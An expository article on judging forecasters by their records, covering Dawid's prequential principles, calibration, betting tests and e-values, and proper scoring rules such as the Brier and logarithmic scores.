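# Predictions of the future as a test of whether a system has an accurate model of its environment

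## Forecasts, observations and what an accurate model means

One way to test whether a system has an accurate model of its environment is to have it forecast what it will observe next and compare the forecast with what happens. For example, a weather service might give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and the tester then records whether it rains. The same test works on a doctor, a physical theory or a computer program, because the tester needs only forecasts from the system. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the method over the twentieth century. Much of the theory comes from the British statistician Philip Dawid, who wrote some of it with the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk. People who use the method disagree about how much a good forecasting record proves, partly because of mathematical questions and partly because they disagree about what "accurate model" means.

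### A game in rounds

Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), set the test up as a game. In each round, a forecaster states the probability $p_i$ that it will rain on day $i$, and then everyone sees the outcome $x_i$, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. After $n$ rounds, a tester judges the forecaster from the lists of forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster here is any person, program or theory that states probabilities for observations before they arrive.

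The game also works for events other than rain and for questions without yes-or-no answers. A forecast can be a mean, or an interval with a probability attached. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the example of a 75% probability that the day's highest temperature in Denver will fall between 63 and 67 °F. Feedback does matter, because a forecaster who had to hand in all of the next year's probabilities on 31 December could learn nothing along the way. In the game, each forecast can draw on everything up to that day, including how the earlier forecasts turned out.

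Whole theories can play too. Suppose a theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Then it also fixes a forecast for each day, namely the conditional probability of rain given the days so far:

$$p_i = P(X_i = 1 \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Conversely, a rule that gives a forecast after every possible past determines a probability for every sequence. One theory is that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days, with every value of that chance equally likely at the start. After $r$ wet days out of $n$, the forecast for the next day is then $(r+1)/(n+2)$, so after three wet days in ten it is 4/12, or one in three. But a forecaster doesn't need a theory. Dawid and Vovk also allow for someone who simply comes up with a number each morning.

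### Why one outcome settles little

A single day's weather can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. A 30% chance of rain, for example, is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's 1982 paper, imagined a person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and certain of dry weather on every even-numbered one. Those beliefs are consistent with each other, but within days something would happen that the person had given a probability of zero.

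When forecasts are less extreme, the tester needs more observations to judge them. If a forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a coin, the probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses is about one in eighteen under those forecasts, so that result gives the tester little reason to doubt them. Eighty or more heads in a hundred tosses is the same proportion, but its probability is less than one in a billion, which gives the tester much more reason to doubt the forecasts.

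A forecaster who does badly on a batch of estimates made all together, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR, can argue with some justification that the errors are correlated, because one bad assumption may have spoiled them all. Dawid showed that this excuse fails when forecasts are made day by day. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a median for tomorrow's temperature, a value that the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. The forecaster's own probability of exceeding the median is then one half *given everything known so far*, including how all the earlier medians fared. So by the forecaster's own probabilities, the exceedances behave exactly like independent tosses of a fair coin. If 80% of the temperatures over many days exceed their medians, the forecaster can't blame a correlation between days, because the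 forecasts have already taken it into account.

Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, gives a clear but impractical answer to how long a run of observations must be to test a theory. A theory is refuted if it assigns probability 1 to an event named in advance and the event fails to happen. For a fair coin, one such event is that the share of heads tends to one half as the tosses go on forever. This rule tests a theory as a whole, not its individual probabilities. For example, a theory that gives heads a 90% chance on the first toss and 50% on every later toss agrees with the fair-coin theory about which events have probability 0 and which have probability 1, so even an infinite record could not distinguish the two.

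Nobody has an infinite record. Kadane pointed out that no finite run of outcomes constrains a limit, and asked what finite sequence should persuade a forecaster that something had gone wrong. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), an interview by Vovk and the probability theorist Glenn Shafer, Dawid admitted that the standard of exactly probability 1 is "completely unachievable". The working version is an old rule called Cournot's principle, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Under this rule, an event of very small probability, picked beforehand, should not happen, and if it does, the theory is in doubt. The event has to be picked beforehand because every particular sequence of a hundred tosses is extremely improbable, and one of them always occurs. How small "very small" should be is a matter of judgement. Dawid wrote in 1982 that he could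 see no clear logical principles for settling such details, though he found the general message unavoidable.

### Calibration

When rain forecasts vary from day to day, the overall share of wet days is only a crude check on them. To check calibration instead, we can group the days with similar stated probabilities and count how many in each group were wet. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on.

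Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days and 80% on each of another ten, and it rains on three of the first ten and eight of the others. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because the probabilities match how often it rained. (Twenty days are far too few to judge a forecaster, but the arithmetic is the same for two thousand.) A second forecaster who gives 55% on all twenty days is also perfectly calibrated, because it rained on eleven of them, but is much less help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The second set of forecasts lacks resolution, meaning that it doesn't separate the days when rain is likely from those when it isn't. Dawid makes the same observation about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, and concludes that calibration alone doesn't make forecasts good. Calibration has often served as a minimum requirement.

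A simple count can also miss an obvious pattern. If it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% passes. But the forecast fails if the tester looks only at days that follow a wet day, because it rains on none of them. Dawid therefore lets the tester choose almost any subset of days, as long as the choice of each day uses only what was known before its outcome.

### The data-generating process, if there is one

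Many statisticians would instead ask whether the forecaster's probabilities match the true probabilities, meaning those of the data-generating process, the probability law that produces the observations. A tester can read this law from the program that runs a simulated world, but there is no way to look it up for rain in Denver, and there is some doubt about whether it exists.

Dawid illustrates the difficulty with a mint whose coins differ in their bias. Suppose, for example, that half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and somebody tosses one coin once. The chance of heads is 90% or 10% if we treat this as a toss of that particular coin, but 50% if we treat it as one of many first tosses of coins from this mint. If the toss had a single physical chance, only one of these values could be correct, and no instrument could measure which. Dawid (2018) similarly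 asks, in *Bruno de Finetti’s Objectivity*, for "the" probability that a student called Thomas will fail a statistics exam. Candidates include Thomas's failure rate on other papers and other students' failure rate on this paper.

Dawid told Vovk and Shafer, "I don't believe there is a data generating process. I think there's just data." On this account, probabilities belong to people's models and depend on the information available, so someone can believe that tomorrow's weather is already fixed and still sensibly forecast a 30% chance of rain. Dawid acknowledged in the same interview that most statisticians assume there is such a process. They can therefore ask how close forecasts came to the true probabilities, while anyone who shares Dawid's view can ask only whether forecasts and outcomes agree.

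### Three things an accurate model can mean

Even people who agree about the process may want different things from a model. Some may want it to give the right probabilities for future observations. Others may want it to be right about hidden states, the parts of the environment that affect the observations without appearing in them, such as the bias of a coin. Others may want it to predict the effects of interventions, meaning what would happen if someone set a variable from outside instead of just observing its value.

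These can differ in a very small world, such as a sealed box that shows either white or black in each round. Alice thinks the box contains a coin with one white side, one black side and a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Bob thinks it contains an urn of the kind the mathematician George Pólya studied. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, and in each round a ball comes out at random and goes back in with a new ball of the same colour. After $r$ whites in $n$ rounds, Bob's urn holds $r+1$ white balls out of $n+2$, so he forecasts white with probability $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Alice's forecast, by the formula for rain given earlier, is the same.

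Alice and Bob will issue identical forecasts forever, so no record, however long, can be evidence for one over the other, even though at most one of them is right about what is in the box. They do disagree about what would happen if somebody reached in. After an ordinary first round that shows white, both put the chance of a second white at 2/3. If somebody instead forces the first round, by laying the coin white side up or picking out the white ball on purpose, Bob's answer stays at 2/3 because his urn still gains a white ball. Alice's answer is 1/2 because she has learned nothing about the bias of the coin.

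The dispute over forecast tests is largely about which of these kinds of accuracy a person has in mind. If accuracy means giving the right probabilities for what the box will show when left alone, Alice and Bob are equally accurate. If it means knowing what is in the box, or what would happen if someone interfered with it, their shared record doesn't settle how accurate either of them is. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that questions about the effects of an action are also forecasts, only hypothetical ones, so a tester who can carry out the action can check them against outcomes. This helps with questions about interventions, but it helps less when someone wants to know about hidden states for their own sake.

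### Where the idea came from

The insistence on observable quantities goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), who held that probability is a feature of a person's description of the world, not the world itself. In Dawid's summary of his position, probabilities apply only to events that somebody could observe, and the main purpose of statistics is to predict future observations. De Finetti claimed less for testing than some of those he influenced. In 1962 he wrote that no fact can prove or disprove a belief, but he allowed that comparing his probabilities with events might influence his later judgements.

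The checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for over half a century when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau took it up in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He warned that forecasters could end up studying the scoring system instead of the weather, and forecasting something other than what they expected. He proposed a score for probability forecasts that was meant to remove that temptation. He also compared the stated probabilities in a series of 85 rain forecasts with how often rain followed. The two were related, but not closely enough, and he advised the forecaster to adjust the probability scale. He attributed some of the early criticism of his method to disillusionment, as people discovered how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

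Dawid heard de Finetti lecture at University College London and concluded that there is little point in making inferences about an unknown mean if nobody will ever find out whether they were right. His 1982 paper grew out of twice-yearly meetings with physicians who wanted to decide which clinical tests were worth the money and had begun discussing probabilistic predictions. In it he proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, whatever the record so far. Dawid thought no realistic forecaster would be so confident, and said the result had weakened his belief in consistency as a complete standard.

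Two years later he based a general approach to statistics on successive forecasting, in a paper for the Royal Statistical Society's 150th anniversary, *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). He called the approach "prequential". *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a later tutorial, explains the word as a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Almost nobody adopted the approach at first. Shafer recalled colleagues who objected that most of statistics deals with observations in batches.

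The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) presented a more popular version of the idea, without statistics, in his essay *Making beliefs pay rent (in anticipated experiences)*. He argued that people should judge a belief by the experiences it leads them to expect, and should discard a "floating" belief that leads them to expect nothing in particular. A belief must meet this condition before there are any forecasts to test or tally. The essay still allows beliefs about things people can't see. For example, to predict when a bowling ball dropped from a roof will hit the ground, a person needs beliefs about gravity and the height of the building, even though neither is itself an expectation of hearing a crash.

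People who use forecasts as a test now hold roughly three views about it. Some follow Dawid's prequential principle, judging a forecaster only by the probabilities it issued and the observations that followed, and ignoring whatever produced them. Others compare rival forecasters using proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster its best expected score when it states its real probabilities. A third group holds that good forecasts are not enough, because a forecaster with an excellent record may still be wrong about hidden states or interventions, so the tester also needs other kinds of evidence. A person can combine these views, for example by using a scoring rule to choose between two weather services while doubting that the winner understands the weather.

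## The view that only the forecasts and the outcomes count

Dawid argues for judging a forecaster by its record alone. He starts from de Finetti's point that people can check statements about observations but not estimates of an unknown mean. Dennis Lindley, a colleague of Dawid's at University College London, used to tell statisticians to concentrate on the observations in their formulas, written in Roman letters, instead of the parameters, written in Greek letters. Dawid went further, and told Vovk and Shafer that prediction was really all that statisticians should be doing. He accepts that some parameters, such as the speed of light, mean something outside any one model. But he sees the variance of a distribution as only part of a description of the data, as de Finetti saw a coin's bias.

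A single outcome still shows little about whether a forecast was right, as with one day's rain. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, met the same problem with models that forecast the next return on the FTSE 100 share index, where the distribution also changes from one return to the next. He proposed asking whether a model serves its purpose instead of whether it is correct. He cited one of Dawid's examples, a Chicago weather forecaster who made 2,820 forecasts of rain between 1972 and 1976. It rained about as often as the forecaster's probabilities implied. Davis thought this left no doubt that the forecaster was doing a good job, although it doesn't show that the forecast for any particular day was right.

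Once Dawid has a record of forecasts and outcomes, he sees no need for a model of whatever produced it. In the 2023 interview he called such a model "excess baggage". One reason is that a theory contains many probabilities that never become forecasts. For example, a theory may include one probability of rain on Thursday if Wednesday is wet and another if Wednesday is dry. If Wednesday is wet, the forecaster issues only the first number, and Thursday's weather provides no evidence about the second. Two forecasters whose theories differ only in the unused number have issued the same forecasts that week, so Dawid would give them the same mark.

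This approach also works on a company's secret program or a person who forecasts by hunch, because the tester doesn't need to know how the forecasts are made. The tester also doesn't have to assume that the days are alike or independent of one another. Dawid complains that most work in statistics and machine learning still relies on that assumption.

### The weak and strong principles

Dawid and Vovk turned this attitude into two rules. Under the *weak prequential principle*, a test may depend only on the forecasts actually issued, $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and the outcomes actually observed, $x_1, x_2, \dots$. They gave two ordinary-looking tests that violate this principle, though it may seem obvious.

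One of them uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probabilities that a theory gives to each day before anybody has seen any outcomes. Write $m_i$ for the marginal probability of rain on day $i$. A tester might require the share of wet days to approach the average of these numbers:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - m_i) \to 0.$$

A forecaster with exactly the right theory can fail this test. Alice, for example, thinks that the sealed box contains a coin and that every bias is equally likely. Before the first round, she gives white a probability of 1/2 in every round. If the coin in fact lands white side up 80% of the time, she fails, even though her forecasts rise towards 80% as she sees more rounds and are as good as anyone could ask for. The tester can avoid this problem by using $p_i$ in place of $m_i$. A tester with only the two lists couldn't work out the marginal probabilities anyway,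 because theories with different marginal probabilities can give the same forecasts along the sequence that occurs.

The other test uses a significance level, which is the probability, under a theory, of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. Suppose Carol expects each number in a series to be about half the number before it, while Dan expects every number after the first to be about 2, whatever came before. They agree about the first number, and both expect the later ones to vary randomly around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 1. If every number turns out to be 4, Carol and Dan issue identical forecasts throughout, because half of 4 is 2. But the tester might calculate how probable it was, before the series began, that the hundredth number would be 4 or more. Under Carol's theory, numbers that far ahead vary around 0, so the probability is 0.00027. Under Dan's,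 they vary around 2, so it is 0.023, about 85 times as large.

Nobody asked Carol at the start to forecast the hundredth outcome, so the tester shouldn't hold it against her that her theory made a 4 on that occasion very unlikely. A tester who cares about forecasts a hundred steps ahead can ask for them at the start and record them.

The tester also has to know how large a mismatch to expect from a good forecaster. Normally this would depend on the forecaster's whole theory, but under the *strong prequential principle* it should not. If the forecaster and nature follow the same probability law, so that the forecasts are as good as possible, the statistical behaviour of the test should be the same, at least in the long run, whichever law they share. Dawid and Vovk also describe this as collusion. For example, if a machine read each forecast and then made it rain with exactly that probability,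 the test should behave the same way however the forecaster picked the numbers.

Surprisingly many tests depend only on the forecasts and the outcomes. For example, the tester can add up $p_i(1-p_i)$ from day to day and stop when the total reaches 100. The number of wet days minus the sum of the forecasts should then be roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A forecaster who always says 50% reaches that total in 400 days and expects 200 of them to be wet. One who always says 10% takes about 1,110 days and expects about 111 wet ones. For both, 30 extra wet days would be three standard deviations too many, and the tester needs no theory to see this. The tester also treats Carol and Dan alike if the test uses the sum of all the numbers instead of only the hundredth, because their two significance levels then agree in the long run.

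### Calibration on days that the tester chooses

Dawid's theorem of 1982, that a consistent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, covers much more than the overall share of wet days. The tester may pick out any set of days, deciding whether to include each one by the day before and using anything known at that time. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of wet days among those selected up to day $k$, and let $\bar{p}_k$ be the average forecast for the same days. If the selection never runs out, then under the forecaster's own probabilities

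$$\bar{x}_k - \bar{p}_k \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The proof doesn't require the days to be independent or alike. Each forecast takes account of the past, so the forecaster expects the error $x_i - p_i$ to be zero on average, whatever came before. The errors on the selected days therefore don't tend to build up in one direction. Dawid divided the error on the $n$th selected day by $n$ and added up the results. The variance of this running total never exceeds $\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2^2} + \tfrac{1}{3^2} + \cdots\right)$, which is about 0.41. A running total with no expected drift and bounded variance must settle down to some value, and this one can do so only if the average error shrinks to zero.

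The theorem would be false if the tester could see a day's outcome before deciding whether to include that day. Such a tester could select only dry days and so fail any forecaster who ever gave rain a serious chance. A tester without foreknowledge can still choose many different sets of days, such as all Mondays, all days after a frost, or all days on which a rival service gave a different forecast. Ordinary calibration is the case where the tester selects days with similar forecasts, such as those close to 30%.

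Dawid thought that this result was awkward for Bayesian statistics. Bayesians ask that a person's probabilities be *coherent*, which roughly means that nobody could use them to set up bets that the person is bound to lose. Suppose a coherent forecaster looks back over many years and finds that it rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast. The forecaster cannot make the seemingly sensible correction of saying 20% whenever 30% comes to mind. The forecaster already knew the record when 30% came to mind today, so the 30% should have allowed for it. Changing it to 20% would mean having two probabilities for the same event on the same information, which is incoherent. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) summarizes the theorem as saying that such a forecaster can learn something about the sequence from bad calibration but will never change its method of inference because of it.

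Dawid found this hard to accept, because he also believed in a version of what Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give probability zero to something that could really happen. A coherent forecaster has to give probability zero to being badly calibrated in the long run, even though that could happen.

Kadane was less troubled by the theorem. He took it to mean only that a forecaster expects, in the infinitely far future, to have learned everything there is to know about rain, apart from some irreducible chance, and he did not find this unreasonable. He found it harder to accept that anyone could have such a complete set of probabilities, since they would have to state in advance how they would respond to every future observation and every new meteorological theory. This seems right, and it makes the paradox less alarming for real people, who have never worked out all their probabilities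 and so can still change their minds.

Dawid advised people to treat their own probabilities as tentatively as a hospital treats a diagnostic program, which it keeps while it works and changes or drops when its predictions go wrong. He admitted that the revised probabilities might do no better. The only way to avoid the conflict between coherence and this kind of revision would be to have a coherent set of probabilities that already took its own record into account, for every selection of days a tester might try. Dawid doubted that such a set could exist, and in 1985 the statistician David Oakes argued that it does not in a short note, *Self-calibrating priors do not exist*.

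### A wrong model that passes a coarse test

The freedom to choose days matters because a forecaster can pass the overall test with a badly wrong model. Dawid illustrated this with the rule that Alice and Bob share, often called Laplace's rule. Its forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, where $r$ now counts the ones. Suppose the outcomes alternate.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
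| Forecast of a 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The forecasts approach 1/2. Over the first hundred rounds they average 49%, and 50% of the outcomes are ones, so the overall calibration is excellent. But the tester can select only the 49 of these rounds that follow a 1. In those rounds the forecast is always exactly 50%, and the outcome is never a 1. If the forecasts were right, the probability of that would be less than one in 500 trillion.

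More data will not help this forecaster. The rule uses only the number of ones and ignores their order, so a longer sequence moves the forecasts closer to 1/2. The overall test can't detect the problem, because Laplace's rule passes it whenever the share of ones settles to a limit, which happens with almost any mechanism. The rule also passes on the rounds after a 1 only if the share of ones there is the same as everywhere else, as it should be if the box contains Alice's coin.

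The finer test can also miss patterns. In the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, half of the rounds after a 1 produce another 1, so Laplace's rule passes. The tester has to look at the last two outcomes to see that two ones in a row are always followed by a 0. Further tests can look for longer and longer patterns. Dawid showed in 1985 that forecasters who pass enough such tests must eventually agree with each other, but a forecaster who has passed a few of them may still be missing something simple.

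### Betting against the forecaster

Betting gives the tester a more flexible way to exploit a pattern, because a gambler can decide how much to risk as well as when. Dawid and Vovk describe a test that goes like this:

1. The gambler starts with £1.
2. The forecaster states the probability $p_i$ of rain. This sets the price of a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. At a forecast of 30%, a ticket costs 30p.
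3. The gambler buys any number $H_i$ of tickets, including fractions of a ticket, or sells tickets at the same price, in which case $H_i$ is negative.
4. Everyone sees the outcome $x_i$, and the gambler's capital changes from $K_{i-1}$ to $K_i = K_{i-1} + H_i(x_i - p_i)$.
5. The gambler may never make a bet that could lead to debt. With £1 and a forecast of 30%, the most the gambler can buy is three and a third tickets, which will be worth £3.33 if it rains and nothing otherwise.

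The forecaster considers each of these bets fair, because its expected gain is zero under the forecaster's own probabilities. If the gambler gets rich, something is wrong with the forecasts. Dawid and Vovk measure the mismatch by the reciprocal of the largest capital the gambler ever reaches. If the capital peaks at £20, the measure is 1/20. This works much like a significance level because, as the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, the probability that the gambler's capital *ever* reaches £$C$ is at most $1/C$ if the forecasts are right.

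The ban on debt is essential because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss until a bet won, and so make money even against perfect forecasts.

On the alternating sequence, a good strategy is to stake half the capital on a 0 in the round after each 1. Laplace's rule gives even odds on these rounds and the gambler always wins, so the capital grows by half each time. It passes £20 in round 17 and reaches about £425 million by round 100. A gambler who stakes half the capital on a 0 in every round loses a quarter of it every two rounds. So when a gambler fails to make money, the forecasts may be good, or the gambler may have missed the pattern.

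Dawid and Vovk call the gambler's capital a *farthingale*, after "martingale", the mathematical term for a fair game. Checking that a game is a martingale requires a probability law for the whole sequence. A farthingale only has to be fair at the odds the forecaster actually offered, so it obeys the weak principle. It also obeys the strong principle, because Ville's inequality holds for every law. If the gambler bets according to a rival's forecasts, the capital is the likelihood ratio between the two forecasters, and its logarithm is the difference between their total logarithmic scores.

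In a working paper first posted in 2009, Vovk proved that for yes-or-no outcomes the betting test is equivalent to the older test of naming an improbable event in advance, as Cournot's principle requires. For any reasonable event that depends only on forecasts and outcomes, the smallest capital with which a gambler can be sure of reaching £1 if the event happens equals the largest probability that any forecasting strategy could give the event. If that probability is zero, a gambler who risks £1 can become infinitely rich whenever the event happens. A tester can use this result to measure the strength of the evidence against the forecasts, but a forecaster who knows the test may be able to choose forecasts that pass it.

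### E-values and tests that can stop at any time

Statisticians have recently revived the betting test as *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It is what a gambler gets back from staking £1 against the hypothesis. For forecasts of one step ahead, the tester can multiply the e-values from successive rounds, as a gambler reinvests winnings.

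The main attraction is that the tester can stop at any time. In an ordinary significance test, the tester has to fix the number of observations beforehand. Someone who checks a forecaster every month and stops at the first bad result has many chances to get one by luck, so the true rate of false alarms is higher than the nominal 5%. Ville's inequality covers all times at once, so a tester can watch the capital for as long as they like and reject the forecasts if it ever reaches 20. Statisticians call this *anytime-valid* testing. Dixit and Martin (2024), in *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion*, built a test of this kind for choosing between statistical models. The gambler bets using a flexible model that predicts each observation from the earlier ones and then updates, a construction they trace partly to Dawid (1984).

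*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applies the method to models that forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models, such as one that forecasts no change, generally did well. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which are more elaborate, gave overconfident forecasts, especially during the financial crisis in the United States and the surge of inflation after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the whole period often missed such episodes. This can happen when forecasts are too low for a few years and too high for the next few, because the errors can offset each other when pooled. The gambler's capital also showed when the forecasts went wrong.

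Forecasts for more than one step ahead are harder to test. If a bank forecasts inflation twelve months ahead, the gambler has to place the next bet before knowing the result of the last one, so the simple multiplication no longer works. Grob and colleagues correct for this by splitting the bets into separate series. With twelve series, the average of their largest capitals has to reach about 135, instead of 20, to keep the rate of false alarms at 5%. Dawid had run into the same difficulty, and told Vovk and Shafer that forecasting a week ahead was an important problem but that he didn't know what to do with it.

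AI forecasters have also needed fine tests. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) used betting to test Chronos-2, an AI model that forecasts series of numbers, on sales at 1,115 Rossmann shops. Chronos-2 forecast, for example, a level that the day's sales would stay below with probability 70%. Bets based only on how often earlier sales had stayed below the forecast rarely made enough money to reject the forecasts in the middle of the range. Bets that also took into account whether the shop was running a promotion, or whether it was Saturday, rejected them far more often. The same tests rejected about 5% of correct forecasts for 1,000 simulated series, as they should, so the rejections of Chronos-2 can't be explained by oversensitive tests alone.

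They also proved a general version of the lesson from the alternating sequence. If the errors can be detected only with information that the gambler lacks, the gambler's capital does not tend to grow, however long the test runs. In a simulation where each outcome depended on the previous one, gamblers who ignored the previous outcome usually reached or nearly reached the end of 1,460 rounds without a rejection, while those who used it often reached a rejection quickly.

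A betting test can also miss a problem if the test starts to adapt to it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a way to monitor a deployed model by betting that its recent errors will differ from those of a well-calibrated model. After a sudden change in the environment, the evidence of a problem fades with time, so a test that doesn't detect the change early may never detect it.

### Dawid's verdict and later uses

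In the 2023 interview, Dawid called the prequential idea "a rather vague principle" and said he was as confused about it as when he introduced it. He didn't think it had much effect on what anybody does, apart from Vovk, Shafer and perhaps a few others. It is vague because many different tests satisfy both principles, and neither specifies which test to use or how long to continue it. Dawid added that in the betting game the idea is no longer even a principle, because the forecasts can be compared only with the outcomes.

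Dawid's view of the prequential principle's influence now looks too pessimistic, at least for the betting test, since Antonov and colleagues cite his paper with Vovk for the idea of using only forecasts and outcomes. Some people also followed the principle without using its name. Dawid mentioned the log-rank test, which medical statisticians use to compare survival in two groups of patients. It combines tables from successive times as if they were independent, although they aren't. Davis found that the published work on financial risk hardly mentioned the prequential principles, while banks everywhere used related methods, which they called backtesting. He also noted that such methods don't help the designers of a flood barrier, who need to know the chance of an extremely rare flood. They will never have a long run of such forecasts to check, so they have to rely on physics and statistical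 models.

Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Prequential posteriors*, used Dawid's framework to fit forecasting models, including neural networks for weather. Let $\theta$ stand for one setting of a model's parameters, and let $L_T(\theta)$ be the total loss of its successive forecasts up to time $T$. Each setting then gets a weight proportional to

$$\pi(\theta)\, e^{-\gamma L_T(\theta)},$$

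where $\pi(\theta)$ is its weight before any data and $\gamma$ controls how much the record counts. Settings that have forecast well gain weight, and nobody has to assume that one of them is true.

An example from earlier work by Dawid and Kostas Skouras shows what this method is meant to find. Suppose a random number is drawn once, at the start, and each observation is that number plus fresh noise. The model can only forecast the same constant every time. The best constant on average, over all the numbers that might have been drawn, is 0. But if the number drawn was 1.3, the best constant for this sequence is 1.3, and the method finds 1.3. On a simulated weather-like system, the method gave better long-run predictions than a standard technique that used a faulty model.

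Researchers who study neural networks have borrowed Dawid's successive forecasts to learn about the model, which he wanted to discard. The network forecasts each item of data before training on it, and the researcher adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual items. The sum is the length of a code that could transmit the data to someone running the same training program. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to Dawid's 1984 paper. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) subtract roughly the length of the code for the same data under the final network, and take the remainder as an estimate of how much information the network contains. This was only a rule of thumb until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that a closely related quantity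 is an upper limit on one measure of the length of the network's description.

Other statisticians doubt that a good record gives people everything they want from probabilities, even if they care only about forecasting. In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) studied conformal prediction, a popular method that puts a range around each prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the outcome. They proved that the probabilities behind these ranges need not be consistent with any single probability law for the whole sequence. They therefore recommend the method as a final check on predictions, and a full probability model for updating probabilities or applying them to new conditions.

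## The view that forecasts should be compared by proper scoring rules

A calibration test or a betting test determines whether one forecaster's record gives grounds for rejecting the forecasts. People who use forecasts often need to compare forecasters instead. A farmer choosing between two weather services has to pick one even if both have faults, and with a long enough record a tester can find fault with almost any forecaster, so the farmer needs a grade for each service.

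A pass-or-fail test of calibration can also rank a worse forecaster above a better one. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of weather that alternates between wet and dry days. As before, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day is not calibrated, because it rains on all of the 75% days, but these forecasts are more useful to someone planning a picnic. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, partly because a forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the weather.

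### Rules under which honesty pays

A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast based on its outcome. Here the number is a loss, so lower is better, though some authors reverse the sign. If the forecaster states a probability $p$ of rain, and $x$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier loss is the squared error, $(x-p)^2$. A 30% forecast has a loss of 0.09 if the day is dry and 0.49 if it rains. (Brier's own formula also adds the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every loss but doesn't affect comparisons between forecasts.) The logarithmic loss is $-\ln p$ if it rains and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, so it depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a 30% forecast, it is 0.36 nats if the day is dry and 1.20 nats if it rains.

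Scoring forecasts by their absolute error, without squaring it, can reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 30%. An honest forecast has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. A forecast of 0% loses 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is only 0.30, and the forecaster does better by pretending to be sure of dry weather. *Forecasting* (2020) mentions an equivalent rule, the linear score, as still in common use.

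A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can never improve their expected loss by stating a probability other than the one they hold. It is *strictly proper* if every other statement makes the expected loss worse. The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes one line. Let $q$ be the probability that the forecaster really holds. The expected loss from stating $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

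The forecaster can't affect the first term. The second term is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$. For someone who thinks the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.22 for saying 20%, and 0.30 for saying 0%.

A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of a rule that counts only how often the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurred. Forecasters can't improve their expected score under this rule by misreporting their beliefs, but forecasts of 51% and 99% for the same outcome get the same score.

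Gneiting and Raftery also tried proper and improper rules on real forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, using 16,015 records from the first half of 2000. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model. The runs were too close together, and the typical error was about 1.55 times what their spread implied. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of runs into a bell curve and, for each rule, found the multiplier for the curve's width that gave the best average score. Four proper rules widened the curve, with multipliers between 1.62 and 2.41. The linear score, which is improper, gave a multiplier of 0.05, so using it to adjust the forecasts would have made curves that were already too narrow about twenty times narrower.

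There are infinitely many proper rules. The American statistician Leonard Savage described how to construct them in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version. For rain, the construction is a drawing:

1. Along the bottom of a graph, mark the probabilities from 0 to 1. Above each probability $q$, plot the loss that an honest forecaster with that probability expects. For the Brier score this is $q(1-q)$, a low arch.
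2. To find the losses for a forecast of 30%, draw the straight line that touches the arch at 0.3. Its height at the right-hand edge is the loss if it rains, 0.49, and its height at the left-hand edge is the loss if it doesn't, 0.09.
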